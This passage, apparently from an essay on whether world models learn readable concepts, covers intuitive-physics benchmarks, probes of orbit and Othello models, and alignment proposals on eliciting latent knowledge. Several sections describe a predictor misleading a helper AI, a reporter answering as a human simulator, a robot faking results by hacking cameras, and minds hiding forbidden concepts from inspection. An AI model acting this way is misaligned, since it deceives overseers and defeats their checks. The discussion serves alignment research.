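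To test the model, the researchers show it the start of a video and have it predict the representation of the next frames. They define "surprise" as the distance between this prediction and the representation of the actual next frames. The videos come in pairs that differ in one event. For example, a ball rolls behind a barrier in both videos but comes out again in only one. The model passes a pair if surprise is higher for the impossible video, so guessing would give 50%.

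V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. On two other benchmarks, it scored 66% (GRASP) and 62% (InfLevel). VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. In a separate comparison on IntPhys, smaller V-JEPA models averaged about 86% for both permanence and continuity, while untrained networks scored about 51% for both. A model trained on only 128 hours of different videos scored above 70% on every property considered.

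Garrido and colleagues concluded that a network can learn intuitive physics without built-in core knowledge. But the models did not learn everything, and what they did learn differed from the infants' early expectations. On the GRASP benchmark, they beat untrained networks on gravity and inertia, but not clearly on solidity. The researchers suggest that the training videos may contain too few interactions between objects.

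Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) then built a harder benchmark, *IntPhys 2*. Its 1,416 videos show realistic scenes, often with a moving camera, and hide objects for longer. The videos come in groups of four. In one group, a ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick. Continuing straight on is physically possible only when the path is clear, so a model can't pass by favouring one kind of movement.

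| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Cosmos | Compressed images that it can turn back into pixels | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| V-JEPA | Learned representations | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Learned representations | 87.2% | 57.5% |

People scored 96.4% on IntPhys 2. Cosmos's high score on the older benchmark also shows that learned representations did not have an absolute advantage over pixels. Limited memory may be one reason for the drop, since V-JEPA processes only a few seconds of video at a time. A model could detect that a duck has vanished while passing briefly behind a post, but lose track of a duck that stays hidden for longer.

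These scores come from models available in 2025. Later studies often train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the answer from a model's internal state instead of from its prediction error. Using probes, *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports accuracies between roughly 55% and 68% on IntPhys 2 for several video generators and encoders. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports 78% for V-JEPA 2 with a probe that combines information across time. This score falls by 61 points, to far below 50%, when the probe gets only a single frame, so it is probably on a different scale from the other accuracies.

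### Does the error measure physics or movement?

The objection to the drawbridge experiment also applies to machines. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the ball either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. If V-JEPA 2's error measured physical impossibility, it would be higher when the ball falls through the platform than when it stops there, and higher when the ball stops over the opening than when it keeps falling.

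Instead, the error was higher for stopping in both settings. Anyone who tested only the opening would conclude that the model had learned that unsupported balls fall. Hristov and colleagues also set a fixed error threshold above which an event counted as impossible. With possible and impossible events weighted equally, this rule was right 53.9% of the time, and it wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos.

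*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) reports a similar problem with filmed tricks in which an object leaves a closed hand. V-JEPA 2's error followed the amount of movement in the video, not the moment that people rated as surprising. A model called LeWorldModel did better in a simpler test. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that the model's error consistently rose when an object suddenly jumped to a random place. But Hristov and colleagues found that colour changes, which don't affect the physics, also raised its error.

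An overall score can be correct for the wrong reason. Xu and Cai used a model trained on video from cameras worn by young children, and compared its error across a whole video with its error at the place and time of the violation. Early in training, the two measures gave different results for 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, the whole-video score was right but the error at the violation gave the wrong result.

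These results weaken the evidence that video models use permanence and continuity, but some remains. V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, whose paired scenes rule out many simple explanations for that score. Even so, a high benchmark score doesn't prove that a model keeps a variable for the hidden ball.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Planetary orbits make a cleaner test than videos because researchers know exactly which quantities determine a planet's path. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. The model's predictions of a planet's next position explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions.

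Newton's theory says that the gravitational force between a planet and its sun is

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues gave the trained model some examples of the true force and trained it further to predict the rest. A model that already relied on Newtonian quantities should learn this quickly. They then used a program to search for a short formula that matched the model's answers.

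The formulas were nonsense and changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. In one, the force appeared to depend on the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities as input, the same search found Newton's law every time.

This is one use of their *inductive bias probe*, which examines how a model generalises from a little new data. In the board game Othello, for example, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers assign each board a random label, 0 or 1, and train a model on some examples. If the model relies on the board, it should give the same answer for any two sequences that lead to the same board. A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 out of 1 on this test, no better than an untrained one (0.71), even though about 90% or more of its top-ranked moves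 were legal.

As a partial explanation, Vafa and colleagues found that the models tended to treat different boards alike if the same next moves were legal on both. That is enough to choose a legal move, but it leaves out details needed for other purposes, such as working out who is ahead. Someone looking for "the board" inside such a model might find only the part needed for the training task.

### Good control with a poor model

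Othello and orbit models only predict, whereas an agent also acts. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three models used for control (DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel) on simple tasks such as swinging up a pole attached to a cart.

They call a world model *faithful* if it meets two conditions. Let s be the true state, a the action, and f the true rule that gives the next state. Let r(s) be the model's representation of the state and f̂ its learned rule. The first condition is

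f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)).

This is a form of equivariance, meaning that pushing the real cart and then encoding the result should give the same representation as encoding the cart first and then applying the learned effect of a push. The second condition, that different states have different representations, rules out the trivial solution of representing every state identically.

To measure the first condition, the researchers had each model predict many steps ahead from the recorded actions, then compared these predictions with its encodings of what really happened. They also tested whether separate networks could recover the true positions and velocities from the representations.

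None of the models solved its task by faithfully modelling the environment. On the cart task with video input, TD-MPC2's controller solved the task even though its predictions ten steps ahead explained only 30% of the variation in the later representations, compared with 97% when it received the true state. LeWorldModel's predictions explained 97% of the variation with video, but it earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 when it received the true state.

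The models represented positions fairly accurately but velocities much less so, probably because a single frame shows where the cart is but not how fast it is moving. When the researchers supplied the true velocities, TD-MPC2's predictions improved from 30% to 81%, but its reward changed little. This is awkward for Q Home's proposal, because continuous and slow movement are regularities in how positions change, and a designer can't rely on reward to teach a model about them.

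LeWorldModel belongs to the same family as LeJEPA, whose recovery theorem assumes a Gaussian world. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that mismatched assumptions or the practical details of training may explain why real models fall short. They tested only three models on simple tasks, so their results show that a model can succeed without being faithful, but not that every model of this kind is unfaithful.

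### The geometry of representations

Models can pick up some of the data's structure even when they don't use it well. Researchers can look for this structure in the *geometry* of a model's representations, meaning which ones lie close together and in which directions they differ.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the orbit model of Vafa and colleagues. That model divides each coordinate into 7,000 bins and starts by giving each bin an unrelated, random list of numbers, so nothing indicates that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Training partly ordered these lists by position, and the best straight-line fit to them explained 86% of the variation in true position. This geometry came from the data, but it was coarse. A circular orbit plotted in the model's learned coordinates appeared as four blurred clouds.

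In a simpler experiment with a point moving back and forth, they measured how the unexplained share of the variation depended on the amount of data D and the number of bins V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for. Doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. More data helped, but the gains eventually slowed in larger tests.

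The colour of an object rarely affects how it moves, so a useful representation might keep colour apart from physical events. The video model V-JEPA 2 does this to some extent. Hristov and colleagues changed the hue of whole videos and measured how far the model's representations moved. The shift fell from about 57% of the typical distance between unrelated videos in the first layer to 8% in the last. The directions of colour changes still contained about 6% of the differences between possible and impossible events, compared with the 0.28% expected from random directions.

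The useful information may lie in the middle of the network. According to French Tech Journal's *interpreting physics in video world models*, researchers who studied V-JEPA 2 layer by layer found that it began to separate possible events from impossible ones about a third of the way through the network.

But a designer could find a clear direction for physical events in a model's representation and still not know whether the model's predictions depend on it. When Hristov and colleagues tried to predict how much more error an impossible event would produce than a possible one, adding their measurements of the last layer's geometry raised the explained variation only from 77.1% to 77.4%.

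### Does imposing a regularity help people find a concept?

There is much less evidence on this question than on whether regularities are present. The closest experiment is the second part of Liu and colleagues' study, which changed the orbit model's design and checked which quantities became easier to read.

They first replaced the bins with continuous coordinates, so that nearby places had similar inputs. This made small errors build up when the model predicted many steps ahead, so they added random noise to the positions during training. Finally, they limited how far back the model could look. With access to 100 past positions, it learned something like Kepler's approach of fitting an ellipse to the path. A linear probe explained 99.8% of the variation in quantities that describe the ellipse, but only about 90% of the variation in the force.

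When the model could see only two positions, the pattern reversed. The probe now explained about 99.9% of the variation in the force and about 90% for the ellipse. A standard approximation in mechanics suggests why. If xₜ is the planet's position at step t, Δt is the time between steps and aₜ is the acceleration, then

xₜ₊₁ ≈ 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ + aₜ(Δt)².

The two known positions give every term on the right-hand side except the acceleration, so a model that predicts well must compute it. In these simulations, acceleration is proportional to force. Given more past positions, the model can continue the curve without computing the force at each point.

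This is evidence that a simple constraint can change which concepts a model contains in readable form. But the regularity that made the difference, dependence on the recent past alone, is not among Q Home's examples. The model also received the planet's coordinates directly, so it never had to find a planet in an image. And Liu and colleagues already knew the formula for force and trained their probe on the force's true values. As they point out, people must know in advance what they are looking for to use a probe.

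Jonschkowski and Brock's test of robotic priors on a simulated robot provides related evidence, but the researchers again knew the right answer and could check against it. A direct test of Q Home's proposal would ask people to find the variable for a strawberry in a constrained model and an unconstrained one, without a known answer to check against, and compare how often they succeeded in each.

Constraining the orbit model to a short history also made its long-range predictions less accurate, because calculating the force from two points is more sensitive to noise than fitting an ellipse to many. A developer who cared only about prediction would therefore choose a model with a longer history, in which the force is harder to find.

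## Can a model obey the constraint and still misuse its structure?

Limiting a model to two past positions, or to smoothly moving objects, constrains its form but not what its parts represent. Training selects whichever permitted model predicts best. If that model uses the permitted objects as parts of a computer, a person who looks inside it will find objects that don't correspond to the ones in the room. Alignment researchers described similar failures well before Q Home's posts.

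### A universe with a giant computer in it

AIXI-atomic is a version of AIXI-tl that considers only simulated universes made of classical atoms, the indivisible atoms of physics before the discovery of the nucleus. All its hypotheses share one format, so a designer can write the goal directly as a count of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

In Arbital's example, this agent has two advantages. Its simulations include ad hoc rules that reproduce whatever the programmers have observed, because classical physics gets some familiar phenomena wrong, such as the light that hot objects give off. The agent also knows where its computer is in each simulated universe, and how to turn the simulated light that reaches its webcam into pixels. A rule that connects a model's world to sensory data is called a *bridging law*.

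Later the agent sees the results of quantum experiments. None of its permitted universes contains quantum fields, but classical atoms can form a computer that simulates quantum physics. The simplest hypothesis that obeys the restriction and fits the results is now a universe containing an enormous computer made of classical atoms, which simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows.

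The goal, however, is defined by atoms in the outer universe. The diamonds in the agent's laboratory are now only data inside the giant computer, so they don't count. The agent tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe around the computer, and Arbital describes the behaviour that would result as unclear.

Arbital also describes the agent as caring only about diamonds made of "fundamental" carbon. The agent compares actions by their expected amount of diamond,

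Σ P(h) · U(h, a),

where P(h) is the probability of hypothesis h and U(h, a) is the amount of diamond under h if the agent takes action a. A universe made of quarks has no effect on the comparison if its probability is zero. It also has no effect if U is the same for every action. Forbidding an agent to believe in quarks therefore leads to the same behaviour as making it indifferent to everything made of them. A restriction to today's physics could fail in the same way if physicists discover something beneath quantum fields.

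### A computer in the starting state

Better physics would not necessarily prevent the problem. *The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics* credits Vivek Hebbar with an example in which a designer writes a quantum chemistry simulator and fixes it as the rule by which the world changes. The search can choose only the starting state and a set of bridging laws that stay the same at every step. The model receives no observations as it runs, so the starting state must contain all the information needed to predict them. The designer knows how the program stores atoms, and hopes to find the diamonds by inspecting the state at any moment.

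But a quantum chemistry simulation is almost certainly *Turing-complete*, meaning it can run any program, given the right starting state and enough room. The search can therefore put a computer in the starting state, let the simulation run it, and have the bridging laws read the predictions from its output. That computer could use a better approximation of physics than the designer's, with more detail where it matters and less elsewhere. The designer's program, used as intended, has to simulate every atom on the planet at the same level of detail.

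The Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms, while a computer weighing a billion tonnes would contain about 10³⁷. If a computer of that size could predict the webcam, a simulation containing only the computer would be about ten trillion times smaller than one containing the Earth. Penalising large or slow models would then favour the misuse.

AIXI-atomic posits a computer because no permitted universe fits the evidence directly. In the chemistry example, a roughly correct universe is available, but the search selects the computer instead because it is simpler or more accurate. The post predicts that even if a further constraint excluded this trick, others would remain, because few combinations of starting state and bridging laws seem to use the simulation as intended. This is plausible, but nobody has counted these combinations.

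The Alignment Research Center found a similar trick while examining a proposal in which a predictor gives some of its work to a second AI that reasons entirely in human terms. People hope that the predictor will describe the world honestly so that it gets useful help. But the predictor could describe an imaginary world where a computer in the corner runs a calculation the predictor needs, and the output determines what happens next. The second AI would then spend its effort on that calculation. People could understand the second AI's picture of the world, but that picture would have almost no connection with reality. So even an ontology identical to the human one can contain an unrelated computation.

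### Why convolution escapes

A model cannot misuse some structures, whatever it learns in training. The convolution filter that turned a row of six pixels into five outputs has only two weights, and shifting the image shifts the output for any values of those weights. A layer with a separate weight for each pixel-output pair would have 30 weights and could treat each position differently.

The guarantee has no exceptions, but like any form of equivariance, it doesn't determine what the output describes. The filter also can't represent a pattern that matters only in the top left corner. In general, the more a structure can express, the less its form guarantees about its meaning. *The optimizer won’t just guess your intended semantics* describes Turing-complete structures as the worst case, but predicts misuse of any structure above some unspecified threshold of expressive power.

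Real networks provide milder examples. "Long Short-Term Memory" (1997) introduced the LSTM, a network with memory cells meant to store information over time. The paper reported that early in training, the network tended to "abuse" these cells as bias cells, which just supply a constant. More recently, Anthropic's interpretability researchers wanted each neuron to represent one concept. They tried to encourage this with a new activation function, the formula that sets a neuron's output, but it did not work, so they turned to training a second network to separate the concepts.

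Turing-completeness does not necessarily defeat the constraint, though. Arbital suggests restricting hypotheses to a rich causal language that can still explain any data. Ideally, the simplest accurate hypothesis in this language would treat diamond as its own category, perhaps number 803,844 in a list that people know how to read. Hypotheses that misuse the structure would still exist, but they would be longer and so less probable. Arbital warns that this approach fails if the language has no natural way to describe the environment except by simulating another program.

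The disagreement then comes down to description length. Let n be the number of bits needed to describe the world as the designer intends, m the length of the shortest program that predicts equally well by any means, and c the number of bits needed to build a computer from the permitted parts. A preference for short descriptions selects the intended model only if

n < c + m.

The value of c doesn't depend on how much data the model has to explain. If the permitted parts fit the world poorly, n can keep growing as data accumulate, until the computer becomes the shorter option.

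### Can smoothly moving objects compute?

Collisions between balls can perform logic. Suppose the paths of two balls, A and B, cross. A goes straight if it arrives alone, but if both arrive together, they push each other onto new paths. A ball on A's new path means "A and B", while a ball on A's straight path means "A and not B". If A is always present, a ball on its straight path means "not B". These operations are enough to build any logical circuit, with walls to steer the balls from one crossing to the next. The balls' positions never jump, and if the balls repel each other gently, their directions also change gradually.

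An AI under Q Home's constraint would not even need to design such a machine, because the constraint limits how each object moves but not the rule that moves it. In the ball game, the scene is 10 metres wide and the cutoff is 0.05. A ball could store one bit of a program's memory by sitting in one of two places 0.4 metres apart. Even if the bit changed in every frame, the ball would score only 0.04, which is below the cutoff. A ban on abrupt turns would slow the program down without stopping it. The part of the model that turns objects into pixels has no such limits, so it could read the balls' positions and display whatever picture the program had computed.

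The rules in *Half-baked idea* might even reward this, because they favour the model in which the largest number of smooth variables contribute to a situation. They would favour a computer made of a million balls over a scene with twelve boxes. The ban on useless variables would not exclude the balls, since the predictions depend on them.

In the game, the AI could also shorten its model by building a computer inside it. The constraint excludes the pseudorandom number generator that swaps the balls, and a model that treats the swaps as random has to record each one. Choosing a pair from 1,000 balls takes about 19 bits, so at one swap per frame and ten frames a second, the record grows by 190 bits a second. Suppose every swap is visible and a generator built from smoothly moving balls takes 100,000 bits to describe. After about nine minutes of video, that description would be shorter than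 the record. As with AIXI-atomic, the model would then simulate what the designer had banned.

Q Home's April version gives a partial answer. It treats whatever the ladder of variables can't capture as noise, and people don't care how the noise model works inside, so the AI could put the generator there openly. But an unrestricted noise model is an arbitrary program, and it could also take over predicting the boxes. A formal version would need a rule limiting the noise model to what the objects can't explain.

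### What would a complexity limit have to exclude?

*Half-baked idea* leaves the complexity limit as an open question. Q Home saw that without a limit, all models would have the same predictive power, and thought the argument about human values gave some evidence that a suitable limit exists. But that argument is about what people care about, and the limit has to reject hypotheses about things nobody cares about.

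The limit has to exclude computers made of permitted objects while still allowing the intended model. A cap on description length does this only if the intended model is shorter than the one containing the computer. A cap on the number of objects would exclude the million-ball computer, but could also exclude a full bookshelf or a sandpit. Forbidding objects to affect each other would prevent computation entirely, much as convolution prevents a layer from treating places differently, but the model could then not represent someone pushing a box.

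Limiting the computation per frame looks more useful for small scenes. Moving twelve boxes forward by one frame takes very little computation, while a program running on balls might need thousands of steps to produce the next picture. The limit stops working in the chemistry example, where the intended model has to simulate a planet's worth of atoms, because a computer may need less computation than that simulation.

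Even a model that contains no computer can attach the regularities to the wrong things. The commenter on *Half-baked idea* who raised atoms, quantum fields and cells meant this simpler failure. An atom in a diamond moves with the diamond, so each of the about 10²² atoms in a one-carat diamond gets practically the same smoothness score as the diamond itself. Q Home's list of properties includes size, which could exclude atoms and cells but not the left half of a box, which is about as big as a smaller box and moves just as smoothly. The commenter thought an AI can get only so far in assigning such properties the way people would want without communicating with them.

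### Continuous in time, abrupt in the latent state

Q Home's posts also answer two objections that the Alignment Research Center had raised against earlier proposals. One of these proposals, by Sam Marks, would require the reporter, which answers questions about a predictor's internal state, to be continuous. Suppose a robber hides the theft of a diamond by raising a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. The robber raises the screen in 1 second, then in half a second, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up in about 0.002 seconds, entirely between two frames. A human simulator, which answers as someone watching the video would, switches from "stolen" to "safe". A direct translator, which answers from what the predictor represents, hardly changes its answer, since the ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event. Penalising large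 changes in the answer after small changes in the predictor's state should therefore favour the translator.

It is difficult to define a small change. A predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely changes the text but greatly changes the world it describes. One could require a representation in which the observations, or the way the world develops, vary continuously with the latent state. The Alignment Research Center doubts that such a representation always exists. It also points out that the properties used to enforce continuity may themselves be discontinuous functions of the latent state. Its example is a ball whose position a few seconds later changes abruptly as its momentum changes gradually. This could happen if the ball needs a speed of 2 metres per second to get over a bump. A ball moving at 1.99 metres per second would roll back and soon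 be metres away from where it would have been at 2.01.

Q Home replies that the principle behind the ladder "could be used to prove" that this can't happen if the basic regularities define continuity, unless something really weird is going on, in which case people should be alerted. The ball at the bump seems to be a counterexample to this claim as it stands. Whether the ball turns back or carries on, it moves slowly, without jumping, and anyone can follow its path. Alerting people to every such case would mean alerting them whenever a ball approached a bump. The regularities describe one path through time, while the objection compares the paths that start from two neighbouring states.

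### Two ways to predict the same game

The other objection concerns the proposal by Shiller and others to train a series of predictors and reporters. They hoped that adapting an honest reporter to a slightly different predictor would always add less complexity than switching to a human simulator.

The Alignment Research Center's counterexample uses two ways of predicting Conway's Game of Life that Christiano and colleagues had described, where one tracks individual cells and the other tracks gliders. Suppose a cell-based predictor adds a glider model and averages the two, giving the glider model a weight of 1%. Its predictions barely change, but the direct translator now needs a complete set of rules for interpreting gliders. If those rules are more complicated than a human simulator, the simpler update is to keep the honest translation for cells and use the simulator for gliders. The reporter's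 honesty then depends on how the predictor stores a fact.

A predictor might have its own internal translator, for instance to convert gliders into cells when an important region needs more detail. This translator could provide a gradual path between the cell model and the glider model. The Alignment Research Center answers that the predictor might do better by using the same bits to improve the glider model until it replaces the old one.

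Q Home hopes to prove that successive predictors need not differ so much, relying on the claim that the ladder has no large gaps, so every variable has another close to it in ease of comprehension. But two variables can be close on the ladder without belonging to similar models. In the ball game, the position of a box scores 0.02 and the average position of 25 unrelated balls scores about 0.04, yet a model built from such averages would have nothing in common with a model built from boxes. A proof would have to bound the difference between whole models, and the no-gaps claim is only about single variables.

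### Concepts with a double

A designer may also want to stop an AI from using certain concepts. In one of Q Home's examples, cameras film a robot whose task is to pile up stones. The robot may use only variables that are easy to comprehend, such as the positions of the stones. Hacking the cameras to show a fake pile would require variables that are harder to comprehend, so the robot should have to pile up real stones.

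This runs into TsviBT's question of how anyone could tell which concepts an AI is using, which TsviBT thought especially hard if the designers can't use the forbidden concepts to state the ban. *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem* (2022) explains the worry. A conceptual Doppelgänger is a second concept that serves some of the same purposes as the first without any obvious connection to it. Before people learned that the morning star and the evening star were the same object, their concepts of the two were Doppelgängers. A mind could likewise avoid its concept of a coffee cup and still handle coffee cups by calculating how to move objects of a certain shape and density.

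A search for parts of the mind that share a lot of information with the known concept might find an exact copy, but it could miss knowledge that is encrypted, spread thinly through other skills, or rebuilt only when needed. Punishing a mind for thinking about something would by default encourage it to form these hidden copies, because it still benefits from understanding the thing.

Q Home answered that the special language for the AI's concepts should make harmful doubles impossible. In the computer made of balls, each ball counts as simple, but a thousand of them together could hold a working model of the camera's software. Q Home does allow simple variables to combine into a complex one, so the group would count as complex once someone had picked it out. But 1,000 balls have about 10³⁰¹ subsets, far too many to score one by one. To rule out harmful doubles, the language would have to make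 explicit every combination that the AI relies on, and Q Home has not described how it would do this.

Q Home says the idea's selling point is that it comes with a story for why it can't fail, or why its flaws should be easy to predict and fix. Charlie Steiner had warned in the same exchange that informal measures make hopeful conclusions easy to reach and hard to trust. The warning seems justified, since both replies to the Alignment Research Center name something to prove but neither contains a proof. The case against the proposal is also incomplete. Permitted objects can certainly carry out unrelated computations, but whether a search would prefer them depends on the resources they require, which nobody has measured for a world model of this kind. Even *The optimizer won’t just guess your intended semantics* expresses fair confidence that people can build structures that keep their intended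 meaning, though not just by defining the parts and naming them. Running the search on the ball game and checking whether the winning model contains boxes would be a start, although the commenter who raised atoms and cells warned that demonstrations in simple grid worlds often let researchers cheat without noticing.

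## Can real-world concepts be found without constraining the model?

If people can find the variable for the strawberry in an unconstrained model, there is little point in imposing a structure that a model can misuse. Some researchers look for properties that this variable would have in any accurate model. Others build tools that read whatever concepts a trained network contains.

### What two batches of coin flips share

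In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but may use completely different latent variables. Alice could be a designer and Bob an AI. Both agents divide the observations into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers.

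The answer depends on two conditions. A variable satisfies *mediation* if the parts X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know its value. It satisfies *redundancy* if we can determine it from either part alone. A variable that satisfies both is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas in a closed box is an approximate example. We can determine it from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know it, learning the detailed state of one portion adds almost nothing to what we know about a distant one.

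If Bob's variable satisfies mediation and Alice's is a natural latent, hers must be a function of his. Bob's variable captures everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, and that includes Alice's variable because she can compute it from either part. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition gives this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his variable, since it trivially satisfies mediation, and Alice would then have to be able to compute hers from X₁ alone. The same applies to X₂.

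In the worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Before flipping, she treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent once we know it. The majority result of the first batch nearly satisfies redundancy, because Carol can usually guess it from the second batch. For instance, if the coin lands heads 70% of the time, both batches will almost certainly contain more heads than tails.

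Her guess is unreliable only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That range covers about 6% of the possible biases, and within it the majority is uncertain by about 1 bit, so the average uncertainty is roughly 0.06 bits (the exact figure is 0.058). By the theorem, once the bias is known, the remaining uncertainty about Carol's majority is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, or about 0.12 bits. An AI that tracks the bias therefore has nearly all the information it needs to tell which side came up more often.

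But the majority doesn't determine the bias. If 900 of the first 1,000 flips were heads, about 900 of the next 1,000 will be too, and knowing only that most flips were heads isn't enough to predict that. So the majority fails mediation, whereas the bias comes close to satisfying both conditions.

### Two cameras on a strawberry

Suppose two cameras film the strawberry from opposite sides of the table. Both pictures show the strawberry's position and the lamp's brightness, and these two facts account for most of what one picture reveals about the other. Any model that explains what the pictures share must then contain both facts. This is true whatever the model's format, even if it contains a giant computer that generates the pictures.

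But the theorem guarantees only that a function from Bob's variable to Alice's exists, and it doesn't limit how complicated that function is. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. Finding the function in an AI is much like training the direct translator that Christiano and colleagues wanted.

Redundancy creates another difficulty because each picture must determine the variable by itself. The identifiability theorems made a similar assumption, which fails when the agent holds a photograph in front of one camera. The theorem tolerates small errors, but it averages them over all cases. If a photograph misleads the camera in 0.1% of cases, the picture leaves an average uncertainty of only about 0.01 bits about whether there is a strawberry. By this measure, "strawberry" and "strawberry or convincing photograph" are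 almost the same variable, but the difference matters a great deal once the agent can take photographs.

Natural latents also leave the choice of coordinates open. The scrambled versions of position and brightness contain the same information as the originals, so they pass the same tests. *The Plan* (2025), an update on Wentworth's research, acknowledges that the theory is much better at identifying the information that models need to pass around than at specifying how to represent it. Choosing observations well can separate some variables. For example, two patches of bare wall share the lamp's brightness but reveal nothing about the strawberry. A shared-structure constraint could then favour coordinates in which the strawberry moves slowly and without jumps.

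Choosing the observations is hard when things move. A strawberry sliding along the table doesn't stay in any fixed pair of image patches, just as a glider doesn't stay in any fixed set of cells. Ruthenis points out in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* that language models somehow cope with this, since they connect the same input variables to different things depending on the text. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) has the same problem. According to *elementary condensation*, the theory implies that any two agents who organise some data well enough will agree on the concepts in it. But *condensation and relevance* notes that condensation, like the theory of natural latents, assumes that the agents already agree on a few given variables. An AI could use Q Home's continuity to work out which patches to follow from frame to frame.

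### Limits in nature and limits in people

Q Home's constraint relies on what people can follow and control, whereas natural latents rely on how the environment behaves. *The Plan* illustrates this with a gas. Each collision between molecules amplifies any uncertainty about their velocities, so after a short time only the gas's total energy, number of molecules and volume are useful for prediction. This is true whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence.

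The two criteria often agree. Wentworth and Lorell expect a natural latent wherever one part of a system almost certainly stays the same over some period while the rest gets thoroughly mixed. A strawberry sitting on a table while air circulates around it fits this description, so Q Home's permanence has a basis in physics as well as psychology.

But they can also differ. Someone might have bet on the 417th flip of Carol's coin. The result is easy to understand, but it can't be inferred from the other flips, so it isn't a natural latent over her two batches. One commenter on *The Plan* argued that concepts such as love, humour and probably consciousness depend on the kind of mind that uses them, and may not be natural for an AI. Another argued that human limits matter even in science, where people draw simple causal diagrams because they can't keep track of many interactions at once. Nobody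 draws one to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, because nobody has an intuitive explanation for it.

A third objection is that the theory treats a particular object and a category such as "tree" as the same sort of thing. An AI that fetches strawberries needs both concepts, because it has to keep track of a particular strawberry and know what makes something a strawberry.

### What many hypotheses share

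Natural latents require dividing the observations into parts. Another approach starts with many complete programs that all fit the observations, and defines a concept as information the programs share. A single program has no obvious division into parts, so half of the strawberry together with half of the table could count as a part. With several programs, we can look for pieces of computation they have in common.

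Suppose one program predicts where the strawberry will roll and another predicts what it will look like next week. Both might begin with the same routine, s, which works out from the camera's data what the strawberry is like. If g₁ and g₂ are the remaining parts of the two programs, the shortest joint description would have length

K(f₁, f₂) = K(s) + K(g₁) + K(g₂),

where K is the Kolmogorov complexity. If s takes 1,000 bits, g₁ takes 200 and g₂ takes 300, writing the programs separately takes 2,500 bits and writing them together takes 1,500. The 1,000 bits saved are the shared routine. With more programs, the same method would give a network of routines, some shared by many programs and some by few.

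This is an outline of a theory, with no method for applying it to real models. No algorithm can compute K in general, so any practical version would need an approximation. The definition also captures the image of the strawberry but not the fruit. All programs that fit the same video share the information in it, including the image, but in some of them the image comes from a photograph. To find the fruit, we would have to compare only programs in which it exists, and to select those we would already need to know how each program represents it.

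Comparing detailed hypotheses to find the concepts they share may also be backwards. A person who wonders how many trees are in a forest starts with the concept of a tree and uses it in each hypothesis, rather than imagining many forests and then discovering what they have in common. A defender could answer that a good method would recover the same concept from the finished hypotheses, even if the concept came first. The method would also have to recognise water as the same thing before and after the discovery that it is H₂O, even though the two theories make different predictions.

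Q Home's ladder could supply suitable programs, because its models predict the same world at increasing levels of detail. Looking for the computation that neighbouring models share would be a more precise version of looking for the most similar variable, but what they share would still include the image.

### Why two sensors agree

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried to identify objects by explaining the correlations they produce. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* uses two sensors, A and B, placed 25 cells apart on a diagonal in Conway's Game of Life. Each sensor fires when its cell is on. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so it takes 100 steps to get from A to B. Scientists who know nothing about gliders notice that B often fires 100 steps after A. If each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps, chance alone would produce this pattern on 0.0001% of steps, but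 it occurs on 0.01%.

The scientists train a model to predict the readings. Suppose the model fills a grid at random, with 10% of the cells on, and runs the rules of the game for 1,000 steps. A rough argument that treats every cell as independent predicts no link between the sensors. A better argument is that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear by chance at the start, the path ahead is often clear, and the rules then carry the glider past both sensors. This predicts the pattern on about 0.004% of steps, which is too low but much closer. A program can check whether a glider caused a new case by looking at whether those events happened in the model, without anyone having to recognise the five cells.

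Other mechanisms can also set off both sensors, such as a pattern called an acorn that grows in all directions. ARC would therefore search for any argument that explains nearly all of the correlation in the training data, say 99.9%, but doesn't cover the new case. If gliders explain 99.99% and acorns the rest, an argument that leaves out acorns still meets that threshold, so the method flags every acorn as a possible fake.

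In the case of a strawberry, the correlation is between its shape, red colour, green stem, seeds and flavour. ARC expects the method to give these verdicts:

| What the agent puts on the plate | Strawberry? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory imitation that looks and tastes right | No | Its appearance doesn't come from the physical properties of strawberries |
| An atom-by-atom copy | No | A copying machine brought the properties together |
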